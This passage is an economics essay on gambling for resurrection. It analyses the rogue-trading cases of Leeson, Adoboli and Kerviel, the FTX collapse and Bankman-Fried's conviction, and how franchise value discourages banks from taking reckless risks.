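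Barings might have survived if someone had found the losses at the end of 1994. The hidden loss was then £208 million and the bank had about £350 million of capital, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). At one point in early February, Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the new year. Then all his markets moved against him. *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* (Davis, 1995) reports that Leeson lost £547 million in the last three weeks, including £144 million in one day. The cost of closing his positions brought the total to £927 million, more than two and a half times the bank's capital.

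### How a doubling strategy works

The imaginary manager who bet 12, then 24, then 48 to keep his firm open was using a doubling strategy, in which the first win recovers all earlier losses and adds a profit equal to the first stake. The table shows what happens to someone who starts by betting £1 million on a fair coin toss and keeps losing.

| Toss | Stake (£ million) | Total lost so far (£ million) | Chance of losing this many in a row |
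|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 63 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 128 | 255 | 1 in 256 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 |

Suppose a gambler bets £1 million on a fair coin toss and doubles his stake after each loss until he wins. If he can afford ten tosses, he has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of winning £1 million and a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing £1,023 million, so on average he makes nothing. If he plays one such sequence every working day, he has a 78 percent chance of getting through a year without a losing day and almost a 50 percent chance of getting through three. Someone with £350 million, as Barings had, would be ruined sooner, because eight straight losses would leave him down £255 million and unable to cover the next stake of £256 million.

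Brown and Steenbeek worry that such steady profits lead the trader's employer to trust him with more money, which makes the eventual loss larger.

Markets differ from coin tosses because a trader who buys more as the price falls can recover his losses without the price returning to where it began. If he buys one contract at 19,000 and another at 18,000, he breaks even at 18,500. Two more at 17,000 lower his break-even price to 17,750. Each purchase makes recovery seem closer but also increases his losses if the price keeps falling.

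### Did Leeson follow one?

Brown and Steenbeek tested this in two ways. They first looked for signs of doubling in Singapore's total trading volume. Leeson was betting that Japanese shares would rise and government bonds would fall, so they estimated his success each day as the change in Nikkei futures minus the change in bond futures. If he was doubling, volume should have risen the day after a loss but not the day after a gain.

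From November 1994 until the collapse, a loss of one percentage point on this measure was followed the next day by about 4,400 more Nikkei contracts than the roughly 25,800 that followed a flat day. Brown and Steenbeek found no statistically significant relationship from July to October 1994, and read the contrast between the two periods as strong evidence of doubling.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the estimate for the earlier months was almost as large, about 4,000 contracts, although much less precise. In the later months, volume also tended to be higher after large gains, but that estimate was imprecise too. Heavy trading after any big price movement could produce this pattern, and the earthquake caused many big movements. Leeson's memoir also describes him buying heavily in late 1994, while *Not Just One Man* says that account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures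 before the earthquake. If the account had none, doubling in it cannot explain the volume in November and December.

The second test used the account's daily positions during its final month. Leeson's bets grew as his losses mounted, and his only sales were modest and came when he was ahead compared with 26 January. The relationship was significant at the 1 percent level, although the data cover only a month and larger bets also cause larger losses. The sales suggest that growing confidence alone does not explain his bets, because a trader who was simply becoming more confident that shares would rise would have had no reason to sell when they did.

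Leeson defended his buying as a way to move the market. Brown and Steenbeek found that Nikkei futures cost only 0.5 to 0.7 index points more in Singapore than in Osaka while he was buying heavily, a tiny difference on an index of around 18,000 or 19,000. He could still have raised prices in both cities, because other traders would have kept the two prices close together.

### Adoboli and Kerviel

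Kweku Adoboli, a trader in the London office of the Swiss bank UBS, lost £1.4 billion over four months in 2011. He recorded real trades late and invented others, some with internal accounts and some with delayed settlement, according to Finextra's *UBS fined £29.7 million by FSA over rogue trading incident*. He also asked colleagues to suspend $1.6 billion of entries in the profit-and-loss records, and nobody challenged him, according to WatersTechnology's *UBS Fined $47.5 Million for Rogue Trading Scandal*. The FSA, the British regulator, found in its notice against the bank, *UBS AG*, that UBS had not supervised the business adequately and lacked systems to detect the trading in time.

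A jury convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud but acquitted him of false accounting, according to Clifford Chance's *FSA update* (2012). His case shows how much a junior trader can hide, but it is weaker evidence of doubling than Leeson's, because either rapidly growing bets or a few enormous ones could have lost that much in four months.

Jérôme Kerviel's behaviour at the French bank Société Générale is harder to explain, because he kept betting after he had recovered his losses. The bank's inspectors reported in May 2008 that he had been hiding unauthorised bets since 2005. In mid-2007 he was hiding a loss of more than €2 billion on bets that share prices would fall. Prices then fell, and he ended the year with a hidden gain of nearly €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet about €49 billion that European shares would rise. The bank discovered the position that month and lost €6.4 billion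 closing it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier gain.

So the reported gain at the end of 2007 is consistent with the bank's published loss. Kerviel may have been trying to recover a loss in the summer of 2007, but he no longer had one in January 2008. He could not report a profit of that size without revealing that he had bet far more than his limits allowed, and he told police that he did not know how to present it to the bank. But the need to hide his bets does not explain why he made the largest one of his career, because he could have closed his positions and tried to release the profit gradually.

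These traders are famous because they lost. A trader who hid a loss, doubled his bets and won would probably have kept his job and gone undetected, as Kerviel did in 2007. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often traders with hidden losses double their bets, or how often doubling works.

### The incentive to keep going

In the incentive explanation, the trader is making a selfish but rational choice. Suppose he has a hidden loss of *L*, and that discovery would cost him *C*(*L*) in lost earnings, disgrace and perhaps prison. He can confess, or he can bet *L* with a chance *p* of winning it all back. If he wins, nobody finds out. If he loses, his employer discovers a loss of 2*L*. He is better off betting if

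(1 − *p*) × *C*(2*L*) < *C*(*L*).

A trader who bets his hidden loss on a fair coin toss will either erase it or double it. He should take the bet unless the punishment for the doubled loss is more than twice as bad, and it usually isn't. The first large hidden loss may already be enough to end his career, which he can't lose twice. Prison sentences don't rise in proportion to the loss either. Leeson received six and a half years in Singapore. The longer of Adoboli's sentences was seven years, according to the FCA's *Kweku Mawuli Adoboli* (2015), although he had lost considerably more.

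If discovery of a small loss brought only a reprimand, *C*(*L*) would be low and confession would be attractive, which could deter the trader from doubling down. Very harsh punishment for any hidden loss, however small, may discourage him from hiding the first one, but it makes confession less attractive once he has.

If this explanation is right, people who trade with their own money should rarely chase losses, because they pay for every further loss themselves. A trader should also take much more risk after he starts hiding losses than he did while his employer could see them.

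### The wish to get back to even

Psychologists have found that people chase losses even when they have nothing to hide. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain gain. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent chose the gamble, although it would lose them 3,200 on average. The money was imaginary and the participants had not already lost any, so the experiment shows only that people may accept a larger average loss to avoid a certain one.

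Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson studied how earlier wins and losses affect risk-taking in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). They told people they had just won or lost money, then offered them another bet.

| What had just happened | The choice | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Equal chances of winning or losing $9, or nothing | 70% |
| Lost $30 | Equal chances of winning or losing $9, or nothing | 40% |
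| Lost $30 | One chance in three of winning $30, or a certain $10 | 60% |

After losing $30, most people refused a bet that could not get them back to even, but most accepted one that could. This would explain why a trader's bets grow with his losses, since small bets soon become too small to recover them. The first row may help explain Kerviel's bets. Thaler and Johnson called it the house-money effect, because people who are ahead often gamble with their winnings as if the money still belonged to the casino. A trader who has just made €1.5 billion might do the same, or he might have concluded that he was very good at predicting share prices.

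Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found similar behavior among professionals in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), a study of 426 traders in Treasury bond futures at the Chicago Board of Trade during 1998. The traders, who were betting their own money, were about 16 percent more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon after a morning of losses than after a morning of gains. After morning losses, they also bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than had prevailed before. The price changes they caused soon reversed, which suggests they were not acting on good information.

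The incentive explanation cannot easily account for this result, since the Chicago traders had no employer to deceive and bore their own losses. But the effect is modest. These traders were somewhat more likely to have a risky afternoon, whereas Leeson multiplied his Nikkei futures position more than fivefold in five weeks. The result is also an average across many traders, and a few of them may have chased losses much more than the rest.

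Alex Imas helped explain why some earlier studies found that people take less risk after losing. In *The Realization Effect* (2016), he gave participants $8 and let them stake up to $2 in each of four rounds on a die roll that paid seven times the stake if their number came up. After three rounds, some participants had to hand over the money they had lost so far. The others did not have to settle until the end. Losers who had already paid took less risk in the last round, while those who had not yet paid took more.

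Realised losses seem to make people more cautious, while paper losses, which they may still recover before settling, seem to encourage them to gamble. A hidden account lets a trader keep his losses on paper. Futures exchanges collect losses in cash every day, but Barings paid Leeson's, and his managers thought they were funding something else. He never had to close the account and accept the result.

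### Where the explanations differ

Both explanations predict that a trader with a large secret loss will take bigger risks, so Leeson's growing bets fit either one. They differ about a trader who has lost money openly. If only incentives matter, he should become no bolder unless his job is at risk. If he also wants to get back to even, he will be tempted to take more risk even when his job is safe, and the Chicago evidence suggests that many traders are.

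These explanations also suggest different remedies. A bank that promised lenient treatment for early confession would change the trader's incentives, but he might still want to recover the money. A rule that forced him to close losing positions quickly would turn his paper losses into realised ones and might make him more cautious. But if he were already hiding something that could end his career, the rule would give him another reason to falsify his records.

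Neither explanation fits well with what Leeson did when he was winning. He says he had recovered his losses by a Friday in July 1993 but was using account 88888 again on the following Monday. He wrote that "it became an addiction". He also had a more practical reason to continue. The profits he reported were partly false, and to remain a star he had to keep moving money out of the hidden account, so getting back to even once was not enough.

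Leeson's memoir is doubtful evidence of his motives, because he had good reason to present himself as a man who had lost control. The official inquiry could not determine why he did it or whether he acted alone. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the British Parliament that legal obstacles had kept investigators from documents in Singapore and that Leeson had refused to cooperate (Hansard, 1995).

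### What concealment does

Leeson later wrote that he first used account 88888 to protect his staff from punishment for their trading mistakes. An honest report at that stage would probably have caused only embarrassment. After he had hidden the losses and reported false profits for months, telling the truth about either would have exposed both. The longer he waited, the worse the consequences of confessing became for him and the more dangerous the loss became for the bank. Investigators in Singapore estimated that if Barings had stopped him at the end of January 1995, it would have lost about a quarter of the eventual amount and could probably have survived.

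Hiding the loss also required further offences. In January 1995, the auditors found a gap of ¥7.8 billion in the Singapore accounts. Leeson claimed that an American broker owed the money and forged documents to prove it. The auditors had accepted his explanation by 3 February. The forgery gained him another three weeks, but it meant he could no longer claim that he had merely made bad trades.

Meanwhile, Leeson was disabling the controls that might have stopped him. Exchanges require margin, a deposit against possible losses, and a trader who cannot pay it has to reduce his bets. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example of how Leeson avoided this. Suppose account 88888 has bought 27,000 contracts and another client has sold 30,000, so the exchange requires deposits on 57,000. Leeson enters a fictitious sale of 26,000 contracts from account 88888 to the other client, and the exchange then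 requires deposits on only 5,000. He cancels the false trade the next morning.

Leeson still needed a great deal of cash, and most of it came from London. Davis reports that Barings advanced £742 million to fund his trading, more than twice its capital. Clarke told Parliament that managers believed much of the money was going to clients, yet did not ask why they were lending more than £300 million against only £31 million of collateral. The managers were in effect Leeson's creditors, but they did not demand repayment because they thought they were financing an unusually profitable business.

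The managers had plenty of warnings, so concealment alone cannot explain this failure. Leeson both made the trades and supervised the staff who recorded them. In August 1994, internal auditors called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four of his duties, but he kept all four. His false profits probably made it easier to ignore the auditors, since few managers want to investigate someone who appears to earn half the firm's profits.

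Brown and Steenbeek raise the possibility that managers knew about Leeson's bets and let him continue because they saw no other way to avoid disaster. In that case, Barings itself would have been gambling for resurrection. However, the bank could probably have absorbed the loss as late as the end of January, so managers who understood the position would have had good reason to stop him. The inquiry instead found managerial confusion and serious failures of control.

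A trader's superiors can chase losses too. At an American subsidiary of the Japanese bank Daiwa, unauthorised trading had lost $31 million by 1984. Bank officers then approved more trading to try to recover the money, and by 1987 the losses had reached $97 million. The officers moved the losses to a company in the Cayman Islands and did not tell American regulators until 1995. Telling a superior helps only if he is willing to accept the loss, and a superior who helps to hide it soon has the same reasons to gamble as the trader.

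## Was FTX gambling for resurrection in 2022?

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was probably gambling for resurrection from June 2022, when he used customers' deposits to repay lenders who could have brought down his trading fund. But he had already put customers' money at risk when he was very rich, and he openly favoured bets that most people would call reckless. Desperation therefore explains the risks he took from June 2022 better than it explains the earlier ones.

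### The exchange and the trading fund

In 2017 Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a fund that traded cryptocurrencies. Two years later he opened FTX, where customers deposited dollars or coins and used them to trade. By 2022 they were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day, according to Judge Barrington Parker's opinion upholding his conviction, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). The opinion is a good record of the testimony but not a neutral history, because after a guilty verdict an appeals court reads the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

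A run is less dangerous for an exchange that holds its customers' deposits than for a bank, which lends them out. The exchange can return all the deposits at once and lose only its future fees. FTX could not do this because much of the money was at Alameda.

Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade without waiting. In return, FTX gave Alameda a line of credit and let its account go below zero. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and ran its technology, testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. These gave it a $65 billion credit line. Wang also testified that some of the money customers thought they were depositing at FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

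FTX's customers were therefore lending to a hedge fund without knowing it, so they could not demand collateral or a higher interest rate. Unlike insured savers, they had good reason to ask what was happening to their money, but Bankman-Fried told them publicly that their funds were safe and that FTX did not invest them.

### Repaying the lenders in June 2022

Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in May 2022, and Three Arrows Capital, a large crypto fund, collapsed soon afterwards. Alameda's net asset value (its assets minus its debts) had been more than $40 billion in late 2021. Parker puts it at around $10 billion in June 2022, and Blockworks' *SBF demanded 7 versions of Alameda’s balance sheet, Ellison testifies* puts it at about $6 billion.

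Either figure would make Alameda comfortably solvent if its assets had really been worth that much. Many were tokens connected with FTX, above all one called FTT. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that the fund had propped up FTT's price to help it get loans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *Alameda propped up the price of ‘Sam coin’ FTT*). A version of Alameda's end-of-June balance sheet, which the news site CoinDesk later published, listed $14.6 billion of assets, including about $5.8 billion of FTT. Alameda could not have sold that much FTT without driving down the price, and the token would be worth almost nothing if FTX failed. Kaupthing, the Icelandic bank, had taken a similar risk by accepting its own shares as security.

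Alameda also had a more immediate problem, because many of its loans were open-term and lenders could demand repayment at any time. Molly White, who followed the trial in her newsletter, writes that Genesis and other lenders began recalling these loans after Three Arrows failed. Genesis alone wanted $500 million. It was in trouble too, and Bankman-Fried reportedly told Ellison that it might fail or default if Alameda didn't pay quickly. He told her to repay every recalled loan, and she testified that he directed her to use FTX customers' money to do it. By mid-June, according to her testimony as reported in Blockworks' *He said, she said*, Alameda owed those customers about $10 billion.

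These repayments moved money from customers to lenders and also kept a gamble going. Suppose a fund has assets of 8 and owes 9 to its lenders and 3 to an exchange's customers. The exchange holds another 9 of the customers' money in cash. If the fund stops now, the lenders and customers share its assets in proportion to what it owes them. If it instead repays the lenders with the exchange's cash, it can keep its assets, which are equally likely to rise to 14 or fall to 2.

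| | Stop now | Repay, and assets rise to 14 | Repay, and assets fall to 2 | Average if it repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders get | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Customers have | 11 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Owner gets | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Repaying the lenders costs the customers 4 on average, of which 3 goes to the lenders and 1 to the owner. The lenders gain whether or not prices recover, while the owner gains only if they do. The total stays at 17 on average because the bet is fair, but the owner would still want to make it at somewhat worse odds.

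The example assumes that the fund is insolvent. If Alameda's assets were worth several billion dollars more than all its debts, borrowing from FTX could have given it time to sell them and repay everyone. The borrowing would still have been unauthorised, but less of a gamble. Whether the borrowing in June was a gamble for resurrection therefore depends partly on what buyers would have paid for Alameda's tokens.

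### Seven balance sheets

Genesis asked to see Alameda's current balance sheet. The Block's *Caroline Ellison prepared 7 different balance sheets to present to Genesis* (2023) reports her account of 19 June. An accurate balance sheet would have shown about $10 billion borrowed from FTX and $5 billion lent to the group's own executives and affiliated companies. They thought Genesis might share the information, so Bankman-Fried told her not to send it and to find other ways of presenting the figures. She prepared seven versions, and he chose one that left out the $9.9 billion owed to FTX's customers.

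Sending that balance sheet was concealment rather than a new bet, but the bet depended on it. The false figures made Alameda look healthy, so some lenders had less reason to demand repayment, and Alameda could ask for new loans. Alameda used FTX customers' money to repay the lenders who left in June. Those who stayed or lent more remained exposed to losses. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* reports that the court found losses of more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for FTX investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

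Ellison testified that she had feared for months that borrowing from customers would ruin both companies, according to FXStreet (2023). She did nothing to stop it, although she had access to the real accounts. Like a trader hiding losses, she had already done things that an honest report would expose.

### Rescuing other companies and looking for money

While Alameda was repaying its lenders with customers' money, Bankman-Fried was offering to save other crypto companies. In June, FTX offered BlockFi, a crypto lender, a $250 million credit line, and in July it agreed to a $400 million one. Alameda offered to lend Voyager Digital, another crypto lender, $200 million in cash and dollar-linked coins, plus 15,000 bitcoin. Voyager borrowed $75 million of this before it filed for bankruptcy in early July.

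Lending to failing companies is risky, but these rescues might also have protected Alameda. BlockFi and Voyager had both lent it money, and lenders that run short of cash recall their loans. Further failures could have pushed down the prices of Alameda's coins. Rescuing competitors also makes a company look as though it has money to spare, so the offers helped hide Alameda's condition. The sums were small next to the $10 billion Alameda owed FTX's customers, so the rescues didn't cause the shortfall.

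By the autumn, Bankman-Fried was seeking investment in FTX from Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, according to Ellison's testimony as reported by Fortune (2023). Fortune also reports the allegation that Alameda was still withdrawing billions of dollars of customers' money to repay loans and make risky bets.

Raising new capital is usually a sign of caution, as it was at distressed American banks, and it reduces a gamble when done honestly. But FTX had a hidden shortfall of several billion dollars, so a new investment might have made customers safer by exposing the investor to the loss. Nishad Singh, who ran engineering at FTX, testified that Bankman-Fried had also told him to falsify and backdate the company's revenue figures.

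Witnesses disagreed about how much Bankman-Fried knew at this stage. Singh testified that Bankman-Fried seemed unsurprised to learn that Alameda was borrowing $13 billion from FTX. Bankman-Fried testified that he was surprised when he learned in October that Alameda's account was $8 billion below zero.

### The run in November

On 2 November, CoinDesk published its story about Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers began to withdraw their money. The FTX-linked tokens that Alameda owned lost value as confidence in FTX fell, so the withdrawals reduced the value of the assets that were supposed to pay for them.

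Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine. Wang testified that this was false because FTX did not have enough to meet withdrawals. Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had believed the tweet when he wrote it, because Alameda still had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts. He said he deleted it when that figure fell to slightly above zero.

On 9 November, Ellison spoke to nearly all of Alameda's 30 or so employees. One of them, who had started work three days earlier, secretly recorded the meeting (Weiss, 2023, *Inside the meeting where Caroline Ellison came clean to Alameda staff*). Ellison told them that Alameda had used customers' deposits to repay its loans and that Bankman-Fried had made the decision.

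The recording is better evidence than most of the later testimony. Ellison, Wang and Singh all testified under agreements to cooperate with the prosecution, which gave them a reason to blame Bankman-Fried. Ellison had no such agreement when she was recorded on 9 November, two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, although she may already have wanted to share the blame.

### Would he have taken the risk anyway?

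In an interview published in March 2022, before the crash, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of making it all disappear, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with caveats about whether the second Earth would add as much value as the first. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in destruction. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

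Cowen was worried because someone who cares only about averages keeps playing, although he is almost certain to lose everything. After ten rounds, there is about a one in 840 chance that anything is left. If it is, there are 1,024 Earths, so the average is 1.22 Earths.

Ellison described a similar attitude at the trial. According to Ben Weiss (2023), she said that Bankman-Fried would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world if heads would make it "twice as good". That flip only breaks even on average, so someone who cared only about the average outcome would be indifferent to it. Being happy to flip would suggest that he liked risk, but one sentence of testimony from a former girlfriend is too little evidence to show whether he liked risk or was merely indifferent to it.

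Neither remark quite explains what he did in June. Someone who cared equally about his customers' money and his own would have had no reason to make a losing bet with theirs. To make that bet, he would have had to believe the odds were good, or to value his own plans for the money more than his customers' claim to it. Most people with billions of dollars would rather keep them than stake them on a chance of having twice as much, but his stated philosophy removes this usual limit on risk-taking.

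Bankman-Fried's behaviour in late 2021 is better evidence than his answers to thought experiments. Alameda was worth more than $40 billion on paper, and he wanted it to borrow $3 billion to invest in start-ups. Ellison told him this would be extremely risky because it would make the fund's balance sheet even less balanced. He said he would go ahead, and in January 2022 he unveiled FTX Ventures. He did not need to take that risk to survive.

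A more cautious owner in Bankman-Fried's position in June 2022 might have been tempted to use customers' money too, because refusing to repay the lenders would probably have exposed everything. But such an owner would have been less likely to get into that position.

### A gamble or an older fraud?

By June, Bankman-Fried was in the position of someone gambling for resurrection. Alameda could not repay its lenders from its own cash. A recovery in crypto prices or a large investment might save it, but if neither came, customers would bear most of the extra loss.

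But on the fraud interpretation, the wrongdoing began much earlier. FTX had given Alameda its special privileges in 2019, the year the exchange opened, and the prosecution's case did not depend on a sudden crisis in 2022. On this view, the fraud already existed by June 2022 and only became more costly then. Bankman-Fried had promised customers that FTX would hold their money, and he broke that promise whether or not he was in trouble at the time.

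Some of the spending also looks more like looting than gambling. Parker writes that customers' money paid for property, political donations and lavish living. Singh had complained about large sums spent on real estate and on deals with celebrities and stadiums. The celebrity and stadium deals might have brought in customers, but a house in the Bahamas could not rescue the company, and a political donation could have helped only very indirectly. The $5 billion lent to executives and affiliated companies is harder to classify, because some of it may have paid for investments.

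The repayments to lenders are the best evidence that looting was not the whole explanation. An owner who expected FTX to fail and only wanted to take what he could would have gained little by sending hundreds of millions of dollars to Genesis. Repaying Genesis made sense mainly if he hoped the companies would survive, or at least wanted more time to run them.

Bankman-Fried's earlier fraudulent use of deposits also helped create the conditions for the gamble, because it left him no safe way out. FTX was once worth $32 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. If it had kept its customers' money separate, he could have let Alameda go bankrupt in June and still owned a valuable exchange, which would have given him a strong reason for caution. But Alameda already owed FTX's customers about $10 billion, so its failure would have caused the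 exchange to fail too.

### Was FTX only short of cash?

Bankman-Fried says that FTX was always solvent and that a sudden wave of withdrawals left it short of cash. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, quotes his definition of solvency as "more assets than liabilities" and considers it his own invention, but it is close to the ordinary balance-sheet test. The difficulty is in valuing Alameda's assets as of November 2022.

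The best argument for his view is that customers have been getting their money back. In October 2024, a court approved a plan to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion, and FTX expected most customers to receive at least 118 percent of what it owed them, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). By the summer of 2026, the main groups of customers had received 105 percent, lenders 103 percent and people with small claims 120 percent, according to iProUP's *Netflix estrena una serie sobre FTX y el fraude*.

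These percentages refer to the dollar value of customers' accounts when FTX failed, near the bottom of the market. Suppose an exchange owes a customer one coin, worth $100, but has only 0.4 of a coin, worth $40, so it is insolvent. If the price then triples, the exchange's holding is worth $120, and it can pay the customer $118, or 118 percent of the claim. The coin it owed the customer would by then be worth $300.

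An exchange could therefore have been deeply insolvent in November 2022 and still pay everyone more than 100 percent of their claims later. Rising crypto prices increased the value of FTX's remaining coins, while its debts stayed fixed in dollars. Customers had borne the risk of a loss but did not get the full gain when prices rose.

FTX and Alameda's investment in Anthropic, an AI company, causes similar confusion. They paid about $500 million for their shares in 2021 and 2022, and the bankruptcy team sold them in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The profit of about $840 million was only about a tenth of the more than $8 billion that the court found customers had lost. Minfin reports that the shares would have been worth about $43 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. That figure excludes taxes, later share issues that would have reduced FTX's stake,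 and the effect of selling so many shares. Nobody would have paid FTX $43 billion for the shares in November 2022. The investment was an excellent bet by Bankman-Fried, but its later success doesn't show that his companies could pay their debts when customers asked for their money.

The recoveries weaken the version of the looting story in which insiders simply spent the $8 billion, because that would have left the bankruptcy team little to sell. Much of the money had gone into coins and companies that were still worth something. Market prices on the day FTX failed may also have understated the value of those assets, because the failure itself frightened buyers. A patient seller could have got more for some of them, but waiting would not have helped with FTT, whose value depended on FTX being sound.

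Bankman-Fried's testimony is also hard to reconcile with a mere shortage of cash. He said Alameda's net asset value was only slightly above zero during the run, with its tokens valued at market prices. Any discount for selling them quickly, or for the collapse of FTX, would have wiped out what was left. Can Sun, FTX's chief lawyer, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him for legal justifications for the missing funds and was not surprised to hear that the facts didn't support them.

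### The courts and the pardon request

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. At the sentencing, Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught", as The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* reports.

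The verdict does not establish whether FTX was solvent. Kaplan let Bankman-Fried testify that he believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, but excluded evidence of what his investments were worth later. The appeals court agreed that this evidence was irrelevant. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision which held that someone who lies to get another person's money can commit fraud without meaning to cause a loss. Customers were therefore victims as soon as Bankman-Fried sent their deposits to Alameda, even if he expected to pay them back. The defence also argued that FTX was a platform for trading with borrowed money, so its customers should have expected to lose access to their funds temporarily. The court answered that no customer had chosen to have money sent to Alameda under false pretences.

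Bankman-Fried asked for a new trial in February 2026, without a lawyer, claiming that he had new witness statements and that prosecutors had threatened witnesses. He tried to withdraw the request in April, but Kaplan refused to let him withdraw it and rejected it on its merits. The appeals court upheld his conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June.

He then petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September to hear the case. He asks whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The government's response was due on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

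The Justice Department also lists a formal application by Bankman-Fried for a presidential pardon, as *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon* (Grinstein, 2026) reported on 8 June. White points out that the type he requested, a pardon after completion of sentence, would restore rights such as voting but would not release him early. According to Kurir's *Kripto-milijarder traži pomilovanje od Trampa*, President Trump had publicly turned down his earlier appeals, and there was no sign that he would grant this one. Unless the Supreme Court or the president intervenes, Bankman-Fried will be eligible for release in 2044.

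## When does the wish to protect a reputation prevent the gamble?

The wish to protect a reputation prevents the gamble when caution would preserve that reputation. The owners of a solvent firm can keep its good name by playing safe, so a valuable name gives them a reason to refuse a reckless bet. If the firm will fail unless it gambles, only the gamble can save its name, so a valuable name makes the gamble more attractive. A person's own reputation can survive the firm's failure, however, and someone who expects to keep some standing after an honest failure has a reason to accept failure rather than gamble.

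### What a solvent firm has to lose

The earlier examples counted only the money left for the owners when the debts fell due, but the owners also have the firm's franchise value, V, which they keep only if the firm survives. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines franchise value as the present value of a firm's future profits after all costs, including the cost of capital. A good reputation is one source of V. Banks can also get it from efficient management, long relationships with borrowers or laws that keep competitors out.

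Suppose a firm has assets of 110 and debts of 100, and its reputation is worth V to its owners as long as it survives. If it plays safe, the owners get 10 + V. If it gambles, its assets have a one-in-five chance of rising to 160. Otherwise they fall to 80 and the firm fails. Gambling therefore gives the owners an average of 0.2 × (60 + V), or 12 + 0.2V, so they will gamble only if V is below 2.5.

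Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley hypothesized that competition had made bank charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose and held riskier assets and less capital. An earlier version, Keeley (1988), tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1970 and 1986. The timing fits, since charters had been losing value for decades before the bank failures, but high interest rates and falling oil prices also hurt banks in the 1980s.

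Demsetz and colleagues extended the test to more than 100 publicly traded holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They estimated franchise value by comparing the market value of each company with the book value of its assets, and measured risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. A company whose franchise value equalled 5 percent of its assets was about 18 percent less risky than a similar company with none. The companies with more to lose made just as many business loans as the others. They were safer because they held more capital and spread their lending more evenly across types of loan.

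These results could partly reflect hidden losses. If investors suspect that a bank has bad loans, its shares will be cheap and probably volatile too, whatever risks its owners want to take. Demsetz and colleagues measured franchise value at the start of each year, before measuring risk, and found a similar pattern when they compared each company with itself over time, but neither step fully rules out this explanation.

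Access to cheap credit can restrain a firm much as future profits can. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, give the example of a firm with assets of 100 and debts of 70, which it must refinance after one period. In each period it can play safe or toss a fair coin to gain or lose 20. If it plays safe, the owners' stake stays at 30. If it tosses the coin and wins, their stake rises to 50. If it loses, the firm has only 80 and lenders expect it to gamble again, so they charge enough to cover the likely cost of bankruptcy, which reduces the owners' stake to 5. The toss therefore gives the owners 27.5 on average, less than the 30 they keep by playing safe, so they refuse it.

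Berg and Heider's model predicts that firms with medium debts will be the most cautious, because heavily indebted firms have already lost access to cheap credit. They found this pattern among American and European companies from 2010 to 2019. Profits varied about half as much at companies with medium debts as at those with much more or much less debt. This is only a correlation, and some companies may have had large debts because earlier risks had gone badly.

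A new firm has less of this protection. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* argues that a long record of repayment can become valuable enough to remove the borrower's conflict with its lenders. It predicts that borrowers with short records will rely more on covenants and monitoring. In the model of *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991), new firms first borrow from banks that monitor them, then use the record they have built to borrow directly from investors.

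### Why a good name does not restrain a doomed firm

Now suppose the firm has assets of only 90. If it plays safe, it fails and its owners get nothing, however good its reputation. If it gambles, they get 0.2 × (40 + V), or 8 + 0.2V, on average. The table shows this average payoff for three values of V.

| | V = 0 | V = 2.5 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent firm plays safe | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
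| Solvent firm gambles | 12 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Insolvent firm plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
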